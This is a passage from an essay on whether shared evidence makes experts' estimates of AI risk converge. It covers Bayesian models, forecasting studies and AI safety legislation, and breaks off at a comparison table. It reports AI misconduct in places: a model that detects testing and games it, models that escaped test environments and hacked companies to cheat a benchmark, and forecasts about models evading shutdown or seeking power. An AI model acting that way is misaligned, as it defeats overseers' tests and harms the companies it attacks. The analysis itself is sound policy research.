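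## When shared evidence makes opinions converge

In the running example, a positive result leads the sceptic and the concerned expert to the same policy, but it widens the gap between their estimates of the danger from 19 to 66 percentage points. This seems to count against the strong version of the argument, that evidence will resolve the disagreement about AI risk as well as improve policy.

That gap is a poor guide to whether they are converging. Both accept that a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 16, so by Bayes' rule it multiplies each expert's odds by 16. The concerned expert's odds start at 24.75 times the sceptic's, and that ratio stays the same after any number of results that both experts read in the same way. A fixed ratio between odds produces a small gap in percentage points when both probabilities are near 0% or both are near 100%, and a large gap in between.

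| Results so far | Sceptic | Concerned expert | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 20% | 19 |
| One negative | 0.2% | 5% | 4.8 |
| One positive | 13.9% | 80% | 66.1 |
| Two positives | 72.1% | 98.5% | 26.3 |
| Three positives | 97.6% | 99.9% | 2.3 |

With this ratio between their odds, the gap between their probabilities cannot exceed 66.5 percentage points. The first positive result widens the gap almost to that maximum, and further positive results narrow it. A poll taken after one alarming test would therefore show more disagreement than before, although two more such results would leave both nearly certain.

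Three positive results count as three pieces of evidence only if the tests are independent, meaning that an error in one does not make errors in the others more likely. Kaur considers a model that detects that it is being tested and follows a single strategy in response. Every result then depends on that strategy, so any number of tests together can reveal no more than the strategy does.

Before the test, each person expects the gap to narrow because each expects the other's estimate to move towards their own. The concerned expert expects the sceptic's estimate to rise on average from 1% to about 3%, while the sceptic expects the concerned expert's estimate to fall on average from 20% to about 9%. Neither expects their own estimate to change on average, since a Bayesian's expected posterior equals their prior. Rosenberg and colleagues collected real forecasters' expectations about future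 evidence.

People who share likelihood ratios never expect a test to widen the gap between their beliefs on average when there are only two possibilities, safe and dangerous, but they can when there are more. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* gives an example with five possible states, where the distance between two people's beliefs starts at 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. One person expects the first observation to raise it to 0.23 and the other expects 0.3, though a second observation always brings them into complete agreement.

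### Unlimited evidence

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that two people's forecasts will merge if both see the same endless stream of data, update by Bayes' rule and agree at the start about what is possible. Their initial probabilities can differ by any amount, such as 1% and 20%, as long as neither person assigns exactly zero to something the other thinks could happen. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, sums up the result as agreement among rational people who are "not too opinionated".

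Opinions can converge slowly. QuantEcon simulated two people watching flips of a biased coin. One began by expecting about 11% heads and the other about 89%. The distance between their forecasts of the whole future sequence started at 0.99. Over 80 simulated coins, it averaged 0.49 after 500 flips and 0.30 after 2,000. This measure is demanding, though, and their forecasts for the next flip differed by only 1.4 percentage points after 500 flips. If one person is certain that the coin lands heads 30% of the time and the other is certain of 75%, their forecasts never converge.

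On its usual Bayesian interpretation, the theorem also concerns only what each person believes will happen, so it cannot guarantee that those beliefs are correct (*Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction*, 2023).

The theorem covers only forecasts of the data, which is a more serious limit for AI policy. Two experts might come to agree that the next model will fail 30% of its safety tests and still disagree about whether a model with that record is dangerous. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, show how such disagreement can persist even with unlimited data.

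Their example is abstract, but it fits a safety test. Suppose one person expects dangerous systems to fail 70% of tests and safe ones to fail 30%, while another expects 75% and 25%. Each is almost sure that their own figures are right to within a narrow margin, but allows a tiny chance that the tests are uninformative, with any failure rate as likely for a safe system as for a dangerous one. If the failure rate settles at 70%, the first person concludes that the system is dangerous. That rate falls outside both of the second person's margins, so they conclude that the tests are uninformative and return to their prior.

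If the two started with priors of one third and two thirds, their final estimates differ by about a third or more, whatever the failure rate turns out to be. Before the tests begin, each is nearly certain that they will learn the truth and the other will not. Even smaller doubts about the tests would not remove the disagreement.

The disagreement is so stark because each person's expectations stop abruptly, whereas most people who expected 75% would regard 70% as close enough. Acemoglu and colleagues find that agreement survives small doubts if a person's confidence falls quickly on either side of the expected rate, as in a normal distribution, but can fail if it falls slowly, as in a Pareto distribution. The Pareto distribution suits someone who is also unsure about the model behind the test. Suppose two people with one such distribution both start at 50%, but one expects dangerous systems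 to fail 60% of tests and the other expects 90%. If the observed rate is 60%, the first ends up at nearly 100% and the second at about 74%. The gap is smaller when the two understand the test more similarly. If they had expected 70% and 75%, and the observed rate were 70%, the second person would have reached about 99%.

Acemoglu and colleagues also prove that when doubts about the tests are small, the two people's estimates come close and stay close for a long time before separating. Governments have to choose after a limited number of tests, so this temporary agreement may be enough.

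### A disputed test

Suppose the sceptic in the running example does not trust the test. Both experts accept that it flags 80% of dangerous systems, but the sceptic thinks it also flags 53% of safe ones, while the concerned expert believes the advertised 5%. A positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 for the sceptic and 16 for the concerned expert. It raises the sceptic's probability that the system is dangerous from 1% to 1.5%, and the concerned expert's from 20% to 80%.

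The concerned expert's odds are now 264 times the sceptic's, up from about 25, so this time the shared evidence has made their opinions diverge. The weak conclusion, that both sides should support the test, also fails. The test is still worth 4 to the concerned expert but nothing to the sceptic, who would leave the system alone whatever the result.

Repeating the test may not help. If the sceptic treated each result as independent, six positives in a row would raise their estimate just past the 10% line. But suppose they think there is a 59% chance that the test is broken and flags every system. One positive result still raises their estimate to 1.5%, but after three it is only 1.35%, and after ten it falls back to 1.07%, because a long run of positives is what a broken test would produce. Acemoglu and colleagues compare this to a search for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive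 residue at three sites would be conclusive evidence, but residue everywhere in the country would suggest that the instruments were faulty.

Checking the test would achieve more than repeating it. If the test cleared an old chatbot that both people considered harmless, the sceptic would know that it did not flag everything. The sceptic would then accept the likelihood ratio of 16, and one positive result on the new system would change their choice.

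### When polarisation is rational

In the disputed case both people raised their estimates, one much more than the other. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, call this parallel updating, as distinct from contrary updating, in which the same evidence raises one person's estimate and lowers another's. Psychologists have often taken contrary updating that drives people further apart as proof of bias. Rational people cannot diverge in this way if they agree about how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis, but they can if a third factor affects what the evidence means and they disagree about that factor.

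Jern and colleagues illustrate this with an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Two spectators agree that white is winning. Both reason correctly, but one thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the stronger player, while the other thinks Smith is playing black and concludes that Jones is.

Jern and colleagues also reinterpret an experiment that Scott Plous published in 1991. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power read the same account of a breakdown that engineers had safely contained, and each group became more confident in its view. Supporters may have thought that breakdowns are inevitable and that containing one shows the plant is safe. Opponents may have thought that a safe plant would not break down. Jern and colleagues claim only that the experiment cannot rule out this reasoning, not that Plous's participants used it. An incident report about an AI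 agent that tried to leave its test environment before its operators stopped it could divide AI experts in the same way. When Jern and colleagues generated random examples with a suitable third factor, rational people moved further apart in about 5% to 12% of them.

Dorst points out a limit to this defence in *Rational Polarization*. Under standard Bayesian assumptions, people cannot rationally predict which way their opinion will move. If a negative result would lower the sceptic's estimate, a positive one must raise it, so a sceptic who expects every result to confirm their view is making a mistake. Dorst allows an exception for ambiguous evidence, where the rational response is not obvious. A precise report therefore makes it harder for people to justify drifting towards what they already believed.

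Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) proves that two people with the same prior must have the same posterior if their posteriors are common knowledge, meaning that each knows both figures, knows that the other knows them, and so on. The sceptic and the concerned expert have different priors, so the theorem does not rule out lasting disagreement between them. It would apply if they had started from the same prior and reached 1% and 20% through different private information, and in that case disclosure could bring their estimates much closer together.

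### Agreeing in advance

All this suggests that the two sides should agree on what each result would mean before anyone runs the test. In the running example, one positive result settles the policy if both people trust the test, but even ten do not if the sceptic thinks the test is probably broken.

The two experts don't have to agree on the exact likelihood ratio. A positive result with a ratio above 11 raises the sceptic's probability above the 10% threshold, and a negative result with a ratio below 0.44 lowers the concerned expert's probability below it. If one expert put the ratio for a positive result at 12 and the other put it at 100, they would still choose the same policy.

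Agreeing in advance helps most when a result is easy to misread. The 520-prompt benchmark is again an example, with harm rates of one in 100 for a dangerous model and one in 200 for an acceptable one. By Kaur's calculation, exactly one harmful output is evidence of safety, because a dangerous model would produce about five on average. That result would lower the concerned expert's estimate from 20% to 3.5%, yet a newspaper could truthfully report that the model had produced harmful output in a safety test.

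The agreement must also cover how testers run the test. Kaur stresses that the rate of harmful output depends on the prompting method, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and the sampling, as well as on the model. Medicine offers a precedent. After disasters such as thalidomide, drug regulators came to require trials with a planned size and a plan registered in advance. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a scheme for reporting AI tests, recommends that evaluators relate their conclusions to decision criteria they chose beforehand and explain which interpretations of a result are valid.

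Experts have shown some interest in this. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compared papers on AI ethics with papers on AI safety and found that about three quarters of each dealt with whether safety claims deserve to be treated as evidence. It concludes that the largest opportunity to bring the two fields together is a joint account of what evaluations can establish. *Expert Survey* (2025) asked AI experts about research priorities, and evaluation methods were among the areas whose value they most agreed on. However, it is much easier for experts to agree that better tests matter than to settle on a likelihood ratio.

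The main difficulty is estimating the ratio. Doctors can measure how often a malaria test misses the disease by comparing it with a more reliable test. Nobody has a collection of catastrophically dangerous AI systems on which to try a safety test, so experts have to estimate its miss rate from theory, and their original disagreement can return. A concerned expert who expects dangerous systems to hide their abilities might think the test catches only 20% of them. A negative result would then lower their estimated probability of danger from 20% to only 17%, and they would still want the restriction.

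An agreement can also be too rigid. If testers later discover that the test questions were in the model's training data, nobody should feel bound by the agreed interpretation. The parties can list in advance the discoveries that would void a result, but a long list gives the losing side many excuses to reject it.

### When no agreement is possible

Sometimes discussion does not produce a shared interpretation. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports that mental-health experts' ratings of an AI system's responses were too inconsistent for consequential decisions, even after a 90-minute session to align their standards. On one criterion, one expert gave 92% of the responses a score of 2, while another spread their scores across 3, 4 and 5. The study attributes this to different views about what an AI system must disclaim, not to confusion about the instructions.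 It also notes that longer discussion might have produced conformity instead of independent judgment. This was a single panel in a different field, but experts who disagree about what counts as dangerous behaviour by an AI agent could have the same problem.

One option is to find a cruder test that both sides trust. Suppose they agree that such a test catches only 60% of dangerous systems and flags 5% of safe ones. A positive result would raise the sceptic's estimated probability of danger to 10.8%, and a negative one would lower the concerned expert's to 9.5%. Either result would therefore lead them to the same policy, which the more sensitive but disputed test cannot do.

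If they trust no test in common, they can still bargain. The sceptic who thinks the disputed test flags 53% of safe systems expects a loss of 5.6 under a rule that restricts the system whenever the result is positive. That is worse than the loss of 1 they expect from leaving the system alone, but better than the loss of 10 from restricting it whatever the result. A sceptic who expects to lose the political argument could therefore accept the rule while still thinking the test is bad.

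## How far evidence has narrowed the dispute about AI

The closest thing to a direct test of whether the two sides converge was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues, whose participants gave the estimates of 20% and 0.12%, ran it in April and May 2023, just after the release of GPT-4. They did so for the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events.

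The institute had run a much larger tournament in 2022. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a global catastrophe by 2100. The median superforecaster, a generalist with an excellent record on short-range questions, gave 2.1%. Neither group persuaded the other much. Some critics thought the superforecasters had never heard anyone make the case for concern well, so the follow-up involved fewer people and gave them more time.

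The sceptical group consisted of nine superforecasters and two specialists. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended or approved many of them. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on a forum and met one-to-one on video every two weeks to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes.

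By the end, the sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of those six said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after GPT-4. So a good part of this small convergence came from political news rather than from news about what AI systems could do.

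The remaining disagreement doesn't seem to come from misunderstanding, since each side could list the other's best arguments in a survey at the end. The concerned participants knew, for example, that sceptics thought it would be very hard to kill every human. But the organisers had picked these 22 participants because they disagreed strongly, so their continued disagreement does not show that experts in general would also fail to converge.

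### Two measures of a good question

Participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts and chose four for forecasts of about an hour. Almost all would have an answer by 2030. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The organisers then calculated what each participant's probability of catastrophe should be if the event did not happen.

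The researchers scored the questions in two ways. They illustrated one score, "value of information", with an imaginary forecaster, Alice, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can replicate itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, her estimate will rise to 28%, and if it does not, it will fall to 15.7%. This question is about as informative for Alice as the highest-ranked questions were for the concerned group, but the answer would give her only 2.08% of the information she would get from learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen.

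The published figures match a standard formula from Claude Shannon's theory of information:

information = H(P(U)) − P(C) · H(P(U | C)) − P(not C) · H(P(U | not C))

Here *U* is the catastrophe, *C* is the crux, and H(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*). H measures how uncertain someone is, and is zero when they are sure either way and highest when they put the probability at 50%. The score is therefore how much uncertainty a person expects the answer to remove.

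The institute's formula for value of information measures how much a person expects to change their beliefs, which need not improve any decision. It leaves out losses, as Howard complained of Shannon's theory in 1966. Suppose Alice faced the choice in the running example, where restricting a system is right if the probability that it is dangerous is above 10%, and her estimates were of that probability. She would restrict the system at 28% and also at 15.7%, so the answer would have no value in the decision-theoretic sense, although it scores well on the institute's measure.

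The formula also shows that the running example assumes an unusually informative test. That invented test would give the sceptic at 1% about 33% of the oracle's information, and the concerned expert at 20% about 48%. Rosenberg and colleagues identified the most informative question for each participant, and the median score for these questions was 5.3% in the concerned group and 9.5% among the sceptics. For example, a concerned participant at 25% would get about 5.3% of the oracle's information from an event with a 20% chance of happening, if its occurrence would lower their estimate to about 6% and its absence would raise it to 29.7%.

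The other score, value of discrimination, measures how much an answer would narrow or widen the disagreement between two people. One pair was Blake, a sceptic at 0.20%, and Yael, a concerned participant at 22.9% (both names are aliases). The question was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could, in the wild, plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade deactivation.

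Blake gave the event a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%. If it happened, Blake's forecast would go to 0.22% and Yael's to 30.5%, widening the gap between them from 22.7 to about 30.3 percentage points. If it did not, Blake's would go to 0.196% and Yael's to 19.4%, a gap of 19.2 points. Rosenberg and colleagues merged the two probabilities of the event by taking the geometric mean of their odds, which gave 22.2%. They also measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale, by how much each person's accuracy score would gain from adopting the other's forecast if the other was right. On that scale, learning whether the event happened would remove 5.35% of the disagreement, which they translate into 1.2 of the 22.7 points. Averaging the two gaps, weighted by the merged probability, gives a slightly smaller reduction of about 1.0 points.

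Neither Blake nor Yael believes the 22.2% figure, so they should expect different amounts of narrowing. By Yael's probabilities, the gap will on average stay where it is, because she cannot expect her own estimate to move on average and Blake's hardly moves. By Blake's probabilities, the gap will shrink to about 20.9 percentage points, because he is fairly confident that the evaluators will find nothing and that Yael will then lower her estimate.

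### Different questions for different people

The question about METR, counting its short and long versions together, was the most effective at narrowing disagreement for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The next best question was the most effective for seven pairs.

The table gives each group's median answers to this question and five others. Each median may come from a different person, so the figures within a row need not average out as one person's would.

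| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find replication, resource acquisition and shutdown avoidance | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1.0% / 0.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1.0% / 0.02% |
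| Experts accept a solution to alignment in principle | 5% | 2% / 23.8% | 5% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Developers try to disable an AI after it seeks power | 30% | 30% / 17.8% | 5% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| US government requires testing before deployment | 80% | 21% / 21% | 10% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

A finding of dangerous abilities would multiply the median sceptic's estimate by ten, but the median sceptic gave such a finding only a 1% chance. Most of the expected narrowing therefore comes from the opposite case, where evaluators find nothing for years and the concerned group becomes slightly less worried. If evaluators did find dangerous abilities, some concerned participants would worry more because dangerous AI would be arriving sooner, while others would worry less because the discovery would have come in time for someone to respond.

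For policy, the rare alarming result could matter more than the likely reassuring one. Suppose a catastrophe is bad enough to justify restrictions when its risk is above 1%, as in the higher-stakes version of the running example. If evaluators found no dangerous abilities, the median sceptic (at 0.10%) and the median concerned participant (at 22.8%) would still want opposite policies, even though their estimates had moved slightly closer. If evaluators did find them, the median sceptic's estimate would rise to exactly the 1% threshold.

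Apart from this question, the two groups mostly wanted to know different things. The concerned group's best questions were largely about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. The sceptics' best questions were about lethal technology, AI interference in elections and real cases of AI systems seeking power. Both groups put the chance of an accepted solution to alignment by 2030 at 5%. Such a solution would lower the concerned group's median estimate to 2% and leave the sceptics' median unchanged.

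Each group's most informative question before 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group's question was about five alignment researchers, including Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah, and the sceptics' was about other superforecasters. Most sceptics would not change their forecasts if the alignment researchers became less worried. The question about the researchers is therefore divergent, meaning that its answer should widen the disagreement on average. Riley, a participant at 30%, would go up to 33.8% if the researchers did not change their minds, while a sceptic at 0.0000001% would not move. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that this pair should expect to end up about 10% further apart.

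The median member of either group would learn nothing about the risk from whether the government required testing, although the groups disagreed sharply about whether it would. This weakens the argument for testing less than it seems to, because test results might reveal a good deal about whether AI is dangerous, as the question about METR illustrates, even though a law requiring tests reveals little. But the finding is a reason to doubt that a testing law would by itself reassure anyone.

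### Why no question did more

The sceptics' low starting estimates explain some of this. A person who puts a risk at 0.1% cannot consistently give more than a 10% chance to later believing it is above 1%, because their average future estimate would then exceed 0.1%. So the sceptics could not expect to move far. However, the comparison with an oracle already allows for a low starting point, and the best question for the sceptics as a group still gave the median sceptic only 1.15% of the oracle's information. The concerned participants had plenty of room to move, and their best question gave 2.43%.

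Rosenberg and colleagues also point to the distance between 2030 and 2100. The two groups agreed on a surprising amount about the long run. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of extinction or another very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Events before 2030 may do little to show which date is more accurate.

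In its summary of the study, the Forecasting Research Institute adds that when people disagree a lot, a single decisive question probably does not exist, since they would already disagree less if it did. This is plausible in general, but Rosenberg and colleagues' own illustration is an exception. Alice gives extinction a 1% chance, and another forecaster, Bob, gives it 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and very unlikely otherwise. Alice gives the growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Waiting to see whether the growth happens would remove nearly all of their disagreement.

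Participants in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues disagreed about what rapid economic growth would imply for the risk from AI. Asked about growth above 15% in a single year by 2070, ten of the 22 said it would raise their estimate of the risk, eight said it would lower it and four said it would make no difference. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, while others thought it would mean dangerous AI was close. The same problem may affect questions that sound clearer. For example, if told that an AI had resisted shutdown, a concerned participant might imagine a system defying governments, while a sceptic might imagine a technicality.

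Several answers together could narrow the disagreement more than any one of them, but the study did not ask participants to forecast combinations. If each answer independently closed 5% of the remaining gap, halving the gap would take 14 questions. Real questions overlap, so it might take more, although a run of surprises could also change someone's whole outlook.

One sceptic's comment suggests that disagreement about the probability of catastrophe may matter less for policy than it appears to. The sceptic wrote that "there should be no difference in the policy response" to a 1% and a 25% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity, since both were much too high. The group medians on a similar question were 1% and 32%. Sceptics who think this way could support the same measures as people with higher estimates without first agreeing on the probability.

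### Better questions and better forecasters

The participants may have chosen poor questions. The Forecasting Research Institute tried a more laborious way to find good ones in *Conditional Trees*, which ran from May 2022 to October 2023. It interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about which events would change their estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI, and wrote 75 questions from their answers. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would affect their view.

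The institute compared 13 of these questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions due to be answered by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.025). Among questions due between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference could have been due to chance.

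People can therefore waste a lot of effort watching for uninformative events. The answer to one popular question, whether a computer would pass a particular version of the Turing test, would give these forecasters 0.27% of an oracle's information. Even the best question from the interviews, whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and meet an ineffectual response, reached only 6.34%. The most informative events, like this one, are also ones nobody would want to wait for. The study had only eight forecasters, all from the group that tends to be sceptical, so it provides little evidence about which questions would move concerned experts.

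Another way to settle the dispute would be to find out which side forecasts better. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. It also reports that accuracy had almost no correlation with forecasters' views on long-run risk, and the most accurate forecasters were neither the most nor the least worried.

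A concerned expert might object that the questions about AI deserve more weight than those about hydrogen prices or carbon capture. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. The superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results AI achieved on three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 24.6% from the experts. This is a reason to trust the superforecasters less on the speed of AI progress. It is weaker evidence about danger, since someone can predict AI's capabilities correctly and still be wrong about whether it will harm people. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change, so neither group had an impressive record.

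### The expert panel in 2026

The institute has since begun to survey the same people repeatedly. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

In spring 2026, nine months after its first forecast, the panel again rated how much AI would affect society by 2040. The scale runs up to 10, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which narrowed the gap between the groups from 0.36 to 0.17.

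This is better evidence of convergence than anything in the 2023 study, because it follows the same 264 people over time. Both groups moved in the same direction, and the one that had expected less from AI moved further, as one would expect if both were learning from the same rapid progress. But the survey does not show why they moved. The question was also about the size of AI's effects, good or bad, so a sceptic could come to believe that AI will matter as much as electricity and still think it very unlikely to kill everyone.

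In the next survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (19 May to 10 June 2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public 35%. In 2022, superforecasters were far less worried than experts about extinction, but in this survey they were slightly more worried than experts about harm of this size.

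The same survey asked experts how likely AI is to kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100. The median estimate was 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. Learning how fast AI progresses could therefore change experts' estimates substantially, and by more than the answer to the METR question would have changed the median concerned participant's estimate in 2023. Experts who agreed on the speed could still differ, because some expected early disasters to lead to protective laws before AI killed that many people.

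How much harm restrictions might do also depends on how fast AI progresses. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes the survey that followed, in which the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. In the running example, rapid progress raises both the probability of danger and the harm that a badly aimed restriction might do. Evidence that AI is advancing quickly could therefore push a concerned expert towards restrictions and give a sceptic a new reason to oppose them.

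Assuming nothing about the speed of progress, the panel's experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The 2100 figure is below the 12% that AI experts gave in 2022, but the two panels had different members, so the difference does not show that experts have become less worried.

### After the break-ins

In the summer of 2026 it emerged that AI models had broken into real companies' computer systems during security tests. ABC News' *'A concern to all'* (11 August 2026) reported disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and cited analysts who were seriously concerned. The sceptics of 2023 had said that real demonstrations would persuade them where theory had not, so these events are a natural test of the claim that evidence brings the two sides together.

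One forecasting question from 2023 was whether developers would try to disable an AI after it sought power. Hacking on the AI's own initiative was one of the behaviours that counted, so the break-ins match that part of the question, but a "yes" also required an attempt to disable or destroy the system. Even a "yes" would have raised the median sceptic's estimate only to 0.20%, compared with 0.12% for a "no". The break-ins do not satisfy the METR question either, since hacking into a company does not by itself show that a model can replicate or evade deactivation. A sceptic who stayed sceptical after the summer of 2026 was therefore behaving much as sceptics had predicted.

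People also disagreed about what had happened. Kervin (2026), in *The AI did exactly what it was told, and that's the problem*, describes OpenAI's models as having escaped a test lab and hacked a start-up to cheat on a benchmark, and stresses that nobody had told them not to. On this reading, the instructions were at fault. Centers (2026), in *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies*, blames the test networks. The security firm Irregular had built them as fakes, but some were connected to the real internet. Centers adds that models can be dangerous without turning evil. Wilkins (2026), in *Suspicion Grows About OpenAI's Tale About Its Rogue Hacker AI*, doubts the company's account altogether.

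Anthropic's own review, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), blamed both the set-up and the models. Testers told the models they were in a simulation, and a configuration error then connected them to the internet. The models dismissed signs that their surroundings were real, which Anthropic judged to be misaligned behaviour, though it found no attempt to hide it. A sceptic can accept all these facts and conclude that engineers should check their network settings, while a concerned expert can conclude that a more capable model with the same recklessness would be a disaster. They give the incident different likelihood ratios because they disagree about how often a basically safe system would behave this way.

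The strongest public reactions in September came from people who already worked in AI. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) lists three. Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and said that neither company was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Amodei warned that AI might be able to take over the whole internet in 6 to 12 months and called for companies and countries to cooperate on pacing development.

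Coxon did change course by resigning, but it is less clear that any of the three had changed sides. Amodei had been worried for some time. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, cites an earlier estimate by Amodei of a 25% chance of human extinction in the next few decades. A few weeks later, two more researchers, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, said that AI companies had often not deployed safeguards on the models they used internally (Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*). Chan had been lead co-author, with Geoffrey Hinton, of a paper on the intelligence explosion, so this warning also came from someone who already took the danger seriously.

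On the other side, Franzen, a technology journalist rather than an AI researcher, remained unworried about extinction after reading the same headlines. Franzen is more afraid that people will use AI to oppress and kill other people. The break-ins are consistent with that view, because whoever controls a model that can hack a company can use it as a weapon.

It is harder to tell whether Narayanan and Kapoor changed their views. They had always declined to give a probability of catastrophe, so there is no earlier figure to compare against. Their plan in November to repeat long tests of AI agents and study how AI spreads through the economy would make sense whether or not the break-ins had changed their minds. The Trump administration's refusal to slow development doesn't show whether its view of the risk changed either, since its stated reason was competition with China.

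These reactions are not enough to isolate the effect of the evidence, because the people who spoke up chose to do so, and those who quietly changed their minds, in either direction, left no record. The three surveys of the institute's panel in spring and early summer might have supplied a baseline, but the last closed on 7 July and none measured the panel's views after the news. On 11 September the institute published forecasts from four AI models, which put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 6%, three times the human experts' figure. The models' individual estimates ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. But the models are different forecasters from the panel, and there is no earlier forecast from them to compare with these.

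More powerful models appeared during the same period, and insiders raised the alarm. Franzen traces the September wave of fear largely to Coxon's resignation, not to the break-ins. If that is right, it fits the 2023 finding that people on each side pay most attention to whether their own peers change their minds. Someone who became more worried in September might have been responding to the incidents, to Coxon or to both.

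Even a careful before-and-after survey could miss the effect of an alarming incident, because the incident can persuade people both that AI is more dangerous and that governments will now act, and the two effects may cancel out. In 2023, half of the concerned participants who became less worried did so because society had reacted to GPT-4. A better experiment would give a random half of the expert panel a detailed account of the break-ins, ask everyone for their estimates, and ask separately how great the danger would be if governments did nothing.

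## What disclosure and testing require and what they cost

Premise 5 of the argument is that evidence costs less than each side expects to gain from it. Whether that is true depends on what disclosure and testing laws require. One federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would make the largest AI developers disclose risks, report incidents and hire outside auditors. In July 2026, after an AI system broke out of its developer's test environment, Representative Erin Houchin of Indiana, one of the bill's sponsors, called this "the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

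### The laws in late 2026

California acted first, when Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047. The law applies to developers of frontier models, the most advanced AI systems, which it identifies by the computing power used to train them. MultiState (2025), a government-relations firm, reports that developers with revenue of at least $500 million must publish a detailed safety framework and report critical incidents to the state. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December, with amendments that brought it closer to California's law, as Gluck (2026) explains in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315.

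In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI that developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It covers smaller models than the American laws do and more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

Congress has not passed an equivalent. In June 2026 Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. In July they introduced a revised version of its frontier-model provisions as the FRONTIER Act. That bill was pending in a House committee in early September (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), and no AI bill had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). On 19 November three other members of Congress published an outline for a separate bipartisan AI safety bill (Office of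 Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared state, European and voluntary rules in *Toward a Federal Framework*. All of them include a safety framework, publication of at least a summary of it, an assessment of each model's risks, and measures to reduce those risks. They differ more in the ways they let outsiders check what a company has written. The last column of the table follows the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

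| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
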